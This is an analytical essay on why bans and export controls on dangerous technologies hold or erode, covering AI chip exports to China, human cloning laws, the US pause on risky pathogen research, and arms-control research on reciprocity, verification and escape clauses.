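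Export limits on encryption failed because of foreign substitutes, but the same argument is weaker for chips. Officials who favour selling chips say that China will build its own if it is cut off from Nvidia. Foreign encryption was already on sale and just as good, whereas Chinese chipmakers were still behind when the controls began in 2022, and the Chinese government had already been subsidising them for years. Once the US did allow H200 sales, China rationed the imports. Selling therefore did little to stop China from building substitutes, though supporters could reply that the offer came too late.

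The gravest consequences came when the United States put another security aim ahead of its controls on Pakistan. This case is closest to the exceptions that armies and police request from other bans, because the government set aside one danger to deal with a more urgent one. The urgent danger, in Afghanistan, lasted ten years, while Pakistan still has its bomb. Officials also face less resistance when both sides of the argument are about security, because the agencies that would normally defend the control are divided.

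These causes often work together, so no single one explains the H200 licences. Nvidia wanted the sales, the government wanted a share of the revenue and a calmer relationship with China, and officials believed that selling American chips there would slow China's development of its own.

### What the controls still achieved

Nuclear controls have the longest record. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. Export rules, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and American promises to defend allies all helped, but no one can say how much each contributed. CoCom's effect is also hard to isolate. However, the Soviet Union ran a large spying operation to collect Western technology in the 1970s and 1980s, which suggests that it could not buy everything it wanted.

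The best evidence that the chip controls had an effect comes from the buyers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. People also paid smugglers, and companies applied to ship 3.4 million chips when the controls were loosened. Woodward and Rogoyski describe weaker evidence from a British and American government test in July 2026. Kimi K3, the leading Chinese open-weight model at the time, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The gap may reflect the chip controls, but it could also come from differences in money, staff or methods, and Chinese companies had been renting the banned chips abroad.

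The controls on chipmaking machines have probably done more than those on chips. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, did not renew a licence for ASML to ship one to China. These machines are about as easy to control as any technology, because they are the size of a bus and have a single maker and a handful of buyers.

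Governments can also tighten export licensing again after loosening it. The United States ended exceptions for the Soviet Union in 1980, stopped H20 exports in 2025 and closed much of the rental route in 2026, all without having to negotiate a new ban. Finland, by contrast, would have to rejoin a treaty to restore its landmine ban. But a new restriction does not recover what has already been sold, and the licensed H200s now in Chinese data centres will keep working for years.

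## Why have bans on human cloning lasted?

Hardly anyone has asked to clone a person, whereas companies applied to sell China millions of chips. Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, no scientist is known to have done it, and no government appears to have sought a security exception. Legislators have changed several related limits on embryo research, each time for medical reasons. In the same years, the United States restricted experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but included a security exception.

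### One technique, two purposes

In cloning by nuclear transfer, a technician replaces the nucleus of an egg, the part of the cell that holds nearly all its genes, with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. A pulse of electricity or a chemical then sets the egg dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it. The embryo has the same nuclear genes as the person who gave the body cell. A few other genes, in structures called mitochondria, come from the egg.

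After five or six days, a cloned embryo is a ball of one or two hundred cells. A doctor could place it in a woman's womb, which would be reproductive cloning, or researchers could take it apart for embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue and would match the donor's body. The laboratory work up to that stage is the same for both purposes. A law that forbids only reproductive cloning is a use ban, and a laboratory that lawfully clones embryos for stem cells already has most of what it would need to violate the ban.

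Cloning is dangerous for mothers and offspring. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb produced from 277 reconstructed eggs. In 2018 a Chinese team reported transferring 79 cloned embryos into 21 female monkeys to get two healthy babies. Two more monkeys, cloned from adult cells, died soon after birth. Researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, so the early steps do work with human cells.

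### What the law forbids

The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep announced her birth in February 1997, and European governments agreed on a treaty within a year. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being with the same nuclear genes as another, living or dead. It took effect in 2001, and about two dozen countries have joined.

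The protocol adds to a broader treaty on medicine, the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997), which lets members restrict some of its protections for public safety, crime prevention, public health or the rights of others. The older European Convention on Human Rights also allows limits on privacy for national security. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report*, the drafters of the 1997 treaty deliberately excluded national security, war and armed conflict as grounds for restrictions. The cloning protocol forbids members to use even the remaining grounds. On paper, the ban therefore allows no exceptions, though a member may leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

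The protocol's weak point is that it doesn't define "human being". The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1998) leaves the definition to each country's law and takes no position on cloning cells for medical research. When the Netherlands signed, it declared that it understood the phrase to mean someone who has been born, which would put cloned embryos in a laboratory outside the ban. The parent convention forbids creating embryos for research, but Britain, which allows that, has never joined it. Laurance, reporting on the protocol in *The Independent*, quoted a British health official as saying that UK law already banned reproductive cloning.

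In November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that Britain's embryo law did not cover cloned embryos, because it defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, which cloning does not involve. Less than three weeks later, Parliament made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman. It could act that quickly partly because nobody argued against the ban. A higher court later reversed the ruling.

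Other countries set heavy penalties. French law calls reproductive cloning a crime against the human species and punishes it with up to 30 years in prison. The maximum sentence is ten years in Japan and five in Germany.

A worldwide treaty failed, although no government defended the cloning of babies. France and Germany proposed a treaty banning it in 2001. The United States and its allies held out for one that also banned research cloning, which countries that allowed such research refused, and so the UN passed no binding ban even on cloning babies. Instead, it drafted a non-binding text calling on states to ban every kind of human cloning so far as it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of life. A UN committee approved the text by 71 to 35, with 43 abstentions (UN News, *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning*). The General Assembly then adopted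 it as the *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) by 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. Britain voted against it because it did not explicitly allow research cloning, and said that British research would go on as before, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*.

The same dispute explains why the United States has no federal ban. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to outlaw cloning for any purpose, but the Senate passed neither bill. More than a dozen states have their own bans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, says that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission, which it would refuse on safety grounds.

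### What the bans have had to withstand

So far the challengers have been few and eccentric. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to a religious sect that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never produced the child or a DNA test. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, said he would clone babies for infertile couples but offered no proof that he had.

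Most infertile couples already have better options, such as donated eggs or sperm. Doctors have strong reasons to avoid cloning, since a failed attempt could lead to miscarriages or a badly ill child, and colleagues would probably shun anyone who tried. The American record suggests that these reasons did more than the bans to prevent cloning. The United States had no federal law against it and plenty of private money for fertility treatment, yet nobody there is known to have seriously tried to clone a person.

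Cloning has little military use. A clone of an outstanding soldier would start as a baby and have a different upbringing, and the army would have to wait some 18 years to learn whether the clone was also a good soldier. The closest thing to a claim of military use concerns living soldiers. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had run tests on its troops in the hope of enhancing them biologically. He published no evidence, and bans on cloning or altering embryos wouldn't cover changes to adults anyway. The American intelligence agencies' 2016 threat assessment listed genome editing alongside weapons of mass destruction, which is an argument for tighter limits rather than an exception.

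The drafters in Strasbourg ruled out exceptions to the cloning ban, and no defence ministry is publicly known to have sought one, though a secret programme could have escaped notice. The ban's survival is therefore weak evidence that their wording would hold if a ministry tried to get an exception.

### Where the line moved, and for whom

Patients and their doctors have pushed much harder against limits on related techniques. Britain moved first on research cloning. In 2001 Parliament allowed embryo research for the study of serious disease, and in 2004 the regulator licensed a team in Newcastle to clone human embryos for stem cells. Demand then fell. The most celebrated results, from Hwang Woo-suk in South Korea, turned out to be fabricated, and in 2006 and 2007 Japanese scientists showed how to turn ordinary skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells without using an embryo.

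Mitochondrial donation came closer to the cloning technique. Some women carry faulty mitochondria that can kill their children. Doctors can move the nuclear genes from the mother's egg, or from a newly fertilised one, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then inherits a small amount of DNA from a third person, which a daughter will pass on. British law forbade implanting embryos with altered DNA but allowed Parliament to make an exception for this disease, and in 2015 the Commons approved one by 382 votes to 128. The government also argued that the procedure was not "genetic modification" because it left the nuclear genes unchanged. Critics reasonably called this definition convenient, but ministers presented it publicly before the vote. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births. Australia legalised the procedure in 2022.

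In the United States, by contrast, Congress has since late 2015 repeatedly renewed a budget clause that stops the FDA from considering any application to implant an embryo with heritable genetic changes, including those from mitochondrial donation. John Zhang, a New York doctor, had already found a route through another country by making an embryo with donated mitochondria in the United States and transferring it to the mother in Mexico. Her son was born in 2016.

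The 14-day limit forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory for longer than two weeks, about the time when the first trace of a body axis appears and the embryo can no longer split into twins. A British inquiry recommended it in 1984, Parliament enacted it in 1990, and many countries copied it. It went unchallenged for decades partly because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule, and people began pressing to change it almost at once. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, replaced its flat prohibition with case-by-case review. Britain's regulator has since recommended extending the limit to 28 days, which only Parliament can enact. Researchers can also build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and these structures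 often fall outside the legal definition of an embryo.

**Heritable genome editing** means changing an embryo's genes so that later generations inherit the change. The 1997 convention forbids any intervention that aims to do this and allows no exceptions, but cancer treatment that happens to alter a patient's sperm is lawful. China had not joined the convention, though its own guidelines prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos had been edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already prevent it from reaching a child. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. In 2021 China made implanting edited or cloned human embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. By the standard researchers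 apply to norms, these responses mean the breach strengthened the rule.

Commercial pressure has grown since then. In 2025 the American startups Manhattan Genomics and Preventive set out to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive, which raised about $30 million, said it would not start a pregnancy before showing that editing was safe, and it has reportedly looked at countries with looser laws, such as the United Arab Emirates. Earlier, in May 2025, three professional and industry bodies for gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. South Africa's 2024 ethics guidelines describe conditions for heritable editing, although lawyers disagree about whether the country's health law permits any.

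Families with sick children argued for most of these changes, and legislators could hear from them, vote, and limit each exception to a named disease or purpose. An intelligence service asking for an exception can rarely be as open about who would benefit. The weakness is that a clinic can move to wherever the law allows its work.

### A pause with a security exception

The American limit on pathogen research began with experiments on bird flu. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and published their methods in 2012. Supporters of such work, called gain-of-function research, hope to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that a laboratory accident could start one. In 2014 federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and smallpox.

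That October the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the deadly coronaviruses MERS and SARS more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. The pause had a one-sentence exception for research that the head of the funding agency found "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". According to a question-and-answer document from the U.S. government (2014), a researcher would ask the programme officer in charge of the grant for an exception, and the officer's staff could refer the request upwards. The final written decision was made by the head of the agency that had chosen to fund the work.

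The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. The Congressional Research Service noted that a single NIH institute had awarded 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year, so the pause affected very little of the field. Francis Collins, the NIH director, later said that the pause ultimately halted 21 projects and that 10 of them received exceptions, according to HealthDay's *U.S. lifts ban on laboratory-made lethal viruses* (2017).

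Most of those exceptions came within two months. CIDRAP's *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* (2014), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that NIH had by then exempted five MERS studies and two flu studies from the pause and had refused no requests. The case for exempting the MERS studies was strong. The scientists were adapting the virus to sicken mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs, and they argued that the changes were unlikely to make it worse for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of the bird flu experiments, agreed that coronavirus work should resume (KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014)). The pause had covered these studies because mice are mammals, and a narrower definition would have excluded them without any waiver. The public reasons for the exemptions were medical, though NIH did not say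 what the two flu studies were. Fouchier, whose work remained paused, never applied for a waiver.

At least one project may have escaped the pause by being redefined as outside its scope. In 2016 the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance proposed splicing pieces of bat coronaviruses into the MERS virus and testing whether the results could infect animals and human cells. Emails published in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* show that NIH staff questioned the plan, then decided that the pause did not apply. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against such research, but the rules did let each funding agency, in this case NIH, settle doubtful cases itself.

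### What replaced the pause

The government planned a pause of 12 months and ended it after 38. The rules have changed several times since.

| Date | Rule on federal funding | How risky work could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | No new money for the listed experiments on three viruses | Waiver from the agency's head, for public health or national security |
| December 2017 | Money allowed after review | A health department panel applies eight criteria |
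| May 2025 | Dangerous gain-of-function research suspended | Agencies may make exceptions but must report them to the White House science office |
| July 2026 | Dangerous gain-of-function research prohibited | A review body checks whether borderline projects fall under the ban |

The 2017 framework replaced the ban with a standard for approving experiments. Reviewers had to find, among other things, that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would work equally well. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that the requirement about safer methods could always be met. If the question is whether one particular strain can evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment will answer it.

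President Trump's May 2025 order brought back a suspension. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed, stating that some research should not happen "in any circumstance". It covers any pathogen and lists seven forbidden outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or reviving an extinct one. It also bars funding for mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules.

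The policy counts research as dangerous only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and under a footnote, officials must weigh the possible benefit of new medicines against that harm. It also doesn't prohibit the development of countermeasures against biological weapons. Agencies can ask for a faster review when research is "critical to national security", but they must also show that the benefits exceed the risks. In 2014, by contrast, a security claim could lift the restriction outright.

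Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Huxiu also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH promised guidance within 120 days, by mid-November, but the policy itself gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027. The suspension stays in place until the guidance and the review body exist.

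All these rules govern research that the government funds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), they mostly don't cover privately funded research, except work with a list of especially dangerous agents. The 2026 policy requires universities that receive federal money to report such private work each year, but companies that receive no federal money can continue it.

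## What predicts that a ban will erode?

Demand for the forbidden act predicts erosion better than anything else in the cases so far, and most comparative studies of arms control support this. The bans on cloning people have held, while the American pause on risky pathogen research gave way to waivers and then to case-by-case review. One difference is that hardly anyone wanted to clone a person, while scientists and the agencies that funded them wanted the pathogen experiments. But part of the evidence that demand predicts erosion is circular, and demand doesn't explain everything.

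### When breaking a ban pays

A government that weighs only gains and losses will break a ban when it expects to gain more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the harm from sanctions, retaliation or disgrace, multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Posner describes similar reasoning in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a short note on a study of the laws of war. In his account, governments obey when the enemy's retaliation would hurt them more than a temporary advantage would help.

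Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forbidden use is worth 15 points to a government in a quiet year and 45 in a crisis. The penalty for a breach is 100 points, and the government has an even chance of escaping it, so the expected penalty is 50. Now add a security exception to the ban. Other governments may complain when someone invokes it, but they can't easily call the use a breach, so the penalty falls to 40 and the expected penalty to 20. The forbidden use is then worth more than the expected penalty in a crisis, though not in a quiet year.

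| Invented example | Expected cost | Quiet year, gain of 15 | Crisis, gain of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without an exception | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | Obeys | Obeys |
| Ban with a security exception | 0.5 × 40 = 20 | Obeys | Goes ahead |

Neither the crisis nor the exception is enough on its own to erode the ban. In quiet years the government abstains with or without the exception, so the exception's supporters can point to a clean record. A crisis then raises the gain from using the technology just when the exception applies, because drafters write exceptions for emergencies. If a worse crisis raised the gain to 60, the government would use the technology under either version of the ban, and the exception would affect only whether doing so broke the rule.

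Real governments don't reason this tidily, and some never consider certain options, as seems to have happened with nerve agents in Finland and Poland. Still, comparing the gain with the expected losses helps to sort the explanations. The earlier cases suggest that eight conditions would each raise the gain, lower the expected losses, or make the forbidden act easier to carry out.

- The state, or the body that the ban binds, badly wants the use and has no good substitute.
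- The rule is complicated or calls for judgement, so that a breach is hard to name.
- Whoever breaks the rule need not fear a reply in kind.
- Outsiders can't easily see a breach.
- The body that wants an exception also grants it.
- Somebody outside the ban can supply the result.
- Stocks, equipment and trained people remain.
- A sudden threat makes the forbidden use look necessary.

### Forty-four attempts to control weapons

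Scharre and Lamberth's review of arms control lists 44 attempts, from ancient Indian laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions. They rate 24 as at least largely or generally successful. Five had mixed or partial success, and 12 failed, collapsed or did not last. They don't know what happened to the three oldest.

Sorting the list by type of rule is more informative. Of the 14 bans on making, holding or deploying a weapon, 13 count as successes. The exception is the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which later collapsed. Of the 13 entries with a known outcome that ban only use, seven succeeded. Three more entries allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not in others, and none was a clear success.

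This fits the idea that a ban lasts longer when the stocks and skills are gone. But four of the 14 successful or once-successful bans concern weapons in Antarctica, in orbit, on the moon and on the seabed, where few generals wanted them. Scharre and Lamberth also made the ratings themselves, and the entries are very unequal, with one covering five nuclear agreements between the same two countries and another covering a type of bayonet. They finished in 2022, when the landmine ban still counted as generally successful.

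"Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control", by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, argues that a ban's success depends on whether states want to control a weapon and whether they can. Whether they want to depends on the weapon's military value, weighed against how horrible people find it. Whether they can depends on how clear the rule is, whether armies are able to obey it, whether others can check, and how many states have to agree. The paper builds on lists of factors by two legal scholars, eight from Rebecca Crootof and six from Sean Watts, which also put the weapon's usefulness at or near the top. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since all three analyses draw on much the same weapons.

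### Enemies who answer in kind

The political scientist James Morrow tested how far reciprocity explains obedience to the laws of war. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports that he studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Democracies were somewhat more likely to keep obeying the laws after an enemy broke them, but Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare."

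According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, Morrow divided each war into pairs of enemies, such as the United States and Japan, and rated how well each side kept the rules on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. When both enemies had ratified the relevant treaty, they were more likely to show restraint, and also more likely to retaliate if one of them broke it. Morrow and Jo, in *Replication data for: Compliance with the Laws of War*, suggest this is because a treaty makes clear what counts as a violation.

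Reciprocity can also restrain the use of a weapon without a treaty. In the First World War, Germany issued bayonets with a saw edge for cutting wood, and the edge reportedly made terrible wounds. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Germany withdrew the bayonets after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier they caught with one.

Morrow's best-known example concerns prisoners in the Second World War. About 4 per cent of the western soldiers Germany captured died in its camps, compared with 57 per cent of the Soviet soldiers. Germany and the western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. The difference in death rates is consistent with reciprocity, but Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and planned to let many of them starve, which would predict the same difference regardless of who had ratified the treaty.

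Morrow's 2014 book *Order within Anarchy* reports two other findings from the data that matter for bans outside war. Violations tend to come early in a war, and compliance varies with how easily individuals can break a rule on their own. For example, any soldier can shoot a prisoner, whereas a gas attack requires a general's order. By that measure, a ban on police face searches is hard to keep, because a single detective can break it by emailing a colleague in the next town to ask for a search.

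Chilton questions how widely Morrow's findings apply. Morrow left out civil wars, which have become much more common than wars between states. Nearly every country has now ratified the main treaties, many of them decades ago, so ratification no longer helps much in predicting how a government will fight. Bans on police use are even further from the cases Morrow studied, because the people officers scan can't retaliate in kind.

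### Inspections that show too much

Inspections raise the chance of catching a cheat, so it is odd that governments seldom agree to them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two rival states. One promises not to arm, and in return the other offers it a better settlement of their dispute. If the second state can only spy on the first, the promise can hold when

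δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A round of secret arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. An armed cheat could expect W from a conflict, compared with V if the deal had simply broken down. The left-hand side is what cheating puts at risk. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses S if the arming succeeds, because new weapons are obvious, or if it fails and spies notice the attempt, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ makes future gains and losses count slightly less than present ones.

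If λ is 0.1, an invented figure, the bracket equals 0.28 when spies notice one failed attempt in five and 0.82 when they notice four in five. This improvement in monitoring almost triples the expected penalty. But inspectors who can confirm that a base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. The inspected state then expects to do worse in a war, and if its prospects worsen enough, no amount of inspection will satisfy both sides.

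Coe and Vaynman find in three arms races that inspections can reveal information a rival could exploit. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it expected the United States to use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to check on Germany, but Britain refused because inspectors would have seen its weaknesses. The two could still agree to limit battleships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

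These three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so the explanation applies widely. But it was developed to explain why governments don't sign agreements, and it is less useful for explaining why signed ones decay. An American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on security grounds, which shows how the same worry can weaken a ban already in force.

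Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in modern times. It assesses whether an outsider can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. The answers for some technologies changed over time, so the paper counts 29 episodes.

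| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16, such as warships and aircraft. Agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | 6, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, which had to be narrow or closely monitored | 5, such as drones and cyber weapons. Almost no agreements |

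Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone". Its only agreement is the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. Anti-satellite weapons fell into this group for two reasons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the late 1970s armed forces and companies used satellites for so many purposes that inspections would have revealed much besides weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time.

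Vaynman and Volpe's study measures whether governments reach agreements and how they monitor them, but not how long the agreements last. It also sets aside politics and the balance of power to isolate the effect of technology. Facial recognition falls outside the data because it isn't a weapon, but it seems to have both of the troublesome traits, as San Francisco discovered when its ban turned out to cover ordinary phones.

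### What counts as the end of a rule

Studies of how norms disappear bear more directly on erosion, though they disagree about what disappearing means. Panke and Petersohn (2012), in *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, are among those who argue that norms can die, with examples including the rules against hiring mercenaries and against sinking merchant ships without warning. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) used six case studies to examine why some challenges abolish a norm and others only limit it. They found that opponents challenge a norm by disobeying it when no international negotiating system surrounds it. Presumably a regular forum lets discontented governments ask for changes first.

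Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reply that both of those norms are still alive. They re-examined four norms that had supposedly died, including the ban on torture and the duty to declare war, and concluded that each had changed, become obsolete or been replaced. They argue that norms survive long periods of disobedience because they belong to larger bodies of rules. The history of gas weapons supports this view, since governments replaced the failed 1899 declaration with a broader ban.

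Percy and Sandholtz count a norm as dead only if it has ceased to exist in any form, and by that test almost no norm has died. The rule against unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant ships survived in this sense in 1942, but it gave merchant sailors little protection. States' conduct is a more useful measure for anyone deciding whether to rely on a ban.

### Scoring the cases

The table scores 13 of the bans on conduct and text together. For each of the eight conditions, a ban gets 1 if the condition held, ½ if it partly held and 0 if it did not, so a higher total means more reasons to expect erosion. The columns are in the same order as the list above.

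| Ban | Wanted | Vague | No reprisal | Unseen | Self-granted | Outside supply | Still equipped | Threat | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 | Kept |
| Expanding bullets in war | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2½ | Largely kept |
| Cloning people | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 2½ | Kept |
| Lethal gas, since 1997 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 3½ | Mostly kept, with breaches that governments deny |
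| Antipersonnel mines, states near Russia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 3½ | Five states left |
| Police face searches, San Francisco | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 4½ | Kept, with a few known breaches |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5½ | Abandoned in both world wars |
| Risky pathogen research, 2014 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 5½ | Many waivers, then replaced by case-by-case review |
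| Tear gas in war | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Ukraine reports thousands of attacks |
| AI chip exports to China | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 0 | 6 | Loosened, then partly tightened |
| Live face scanning by police, EU | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 6 | Too early to say |
| Strong encryption exports | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6½ | Dropped in 2000 |
| Police face searches, New Orleans | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6½ | Loosened, then bypassed |

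The individual columns are more informative than the totals. The totals match the outcomes suspiciously well, but anyone filling in such a table knows how each case ended, and many of the scores could reasonably move by half a point. Adding the columns also assumes that each matters equally, which nobody has shown.

The "Wanted" column separates the cases best. The four bans that have held score 0 or ½, and every ban that people loosened, left or repeatedly broke scores 1. The "Self-granted" column is the next best. In all five bans that score 1 there, the navy, ministry or agency that wanted the forbidden thing could decide for itself that its case was special, and all five bans lost much of their force. The landmine ban is the main case this column doesn't explain, since five states left it even though it allowed no exceptions.

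A sudden threat, the reason governments usually cite, predicts almost nothing by itself. Four of the six bans that faced a serious threat gave way. So did three of the five that faced none, mostly for the sake of trade or research. A ban seems more likely to give way when the forbidden act would be a good response to the threat. Two world wars did not bring back expanding bullets, which most armies had already replaced. The calculation with invented numbers shows the same pattern, because tripling a very small gain still leaves a small gain.

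The "Wanted" column has a serious problem. Often the best evidence that an army didn't much want a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, which makes the explanation circular. A fairer score would use only what governments did before the ban. Some had built up large stocks of chemical agents, so lethal gas would score 1, the same as mines. Demand would then no longer explain why states near Russia left the mine treaty but stayed in the chemical weapons treaty.

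Stigma and fear of being associated with disreputable states would have to explain it. The table has no column for them because they are hard to score without looking at the outcome. Mines also had a stigma, which proved too weak but may have looked strong enough in 2015, when Finland finished destroying its mines.

### Landmines, lasers and cloning

Three of the cases, including the landmine ban, don't fit the simplest versions of the predictors. The landmine ban is about as simple as a treaty gets, so Schelling's reasoning suggests that it should have held. By 2022, Scharre and Lamberth had noted that Ukraine and Finland had both suggested in 2014 that they might withdraw, and that countries watching Russia's invasion might regret giving up a weapon with clear military value. Theirs is one of the few forecasts in this field made before the event, and they based it on the weapon's military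 value rather than the treaty's simplicity.

They also point out that the ban on anti-personnel mines has exceptions written into its definition, which allows anti-vehicle mines even when these have devices that kill a person who tampers with them. The cluster munitions treaty goes further, because its definition leaves out some cluster munitions even though the ban is presented as total. Australia wanted to keep a shell that releases two anti-tank charges, so it made sure that the definition excluded that shell.

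A country that wanted antipersonnel mines against Russian infantry could not rely on a clause of this kind, so it could only obey the ban or leave. A ban's simplicity may therefore affect how it fails more than whether it fails. The five governments left openly and on a known date. The rule against tear gas in war depends on what counts as warfare, and it has weakened gradually through disputed uses of grenades, without any government having to announce anything. An open exit is probably better for the people a ban protects, because other states can at least see it coming and respond.

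The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, but a ban can be verified without them if governments have other ways to detect violations. Vaynman and Volpe count laser weapons among eight episodes in which states agreed on limits and relied on their own intelligence to check them. A blinding weapon would also be hard to use secretly, since its victims would survive with an unusual injury. None of this comes close to proving that no army has such lasers in storage, but it may be enough for a weapon that armies can replace with a dazzler.

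Cloning raises the same question about reciprocity, since no country refrains from cloning people for fear that another will clone people in response. In the invented calculation, when the gain from a breach is close to zero, the penalty and the chance of incurring it hardly matter. Reciprocity and verification are needed to restrain people who are tempted to breach a ban, so cases in which nobody was tempted can't show whether these restraints work.

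That leaves nine bans in the table on things that somebody badly wanted. San Francisco's has held up best so far, excluding the EU's, which is too new to judge. It is the only one of the nine to score 0 for equipment. New Orleans scores 1 and also faced a worse threat. Comparing two cities can't establish which difference mattered, but the result agrees with the pattern in Scharre and Lamberth's list, where bans on having a weapon did better than bans on using it.

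### Can exceptions make a ban last longer?

Exceptions can weaken a ban, but many treaty scholars also see them as a way to keep states in it. The invented government whose gain rises to 60, for example, will go ahead whether or not the ban allows it. If the ban has an exception, the government can use it and go back to observing the ban afterwards. Without one, it has to break the ban openly or leave, and either may damage the ban for everyone else.

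Rosendorff and Milner (2001) made this argument for trade agreements in *The optimal design of international trade institutions*. In their model, governments sometimes come under unexpected political pressure to protect an industry. An agreement is easier to reach and lasts longer if it lets them suspend their commitments temporarily in return for a penalty fixed in advance. If the penalty is too small, governments will suspend their commitments all the time, and if it is too large, they may as well cheat.

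States seem to care about such provisions. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examines a random sample of UN-registered agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a withdrawal clause but no clause for temporary escape. Helfer's survey of this research, *Flexibility in International Agreements*, cites a related study by Koremenos and Nau of 142 treaties, about 60 per cent of which had a withdrawal clause. Human rights treaties almost always had one, but more than half of the security treaties did not. Treaties that gave members a stronger incentive to cheat tended to require longer notice.

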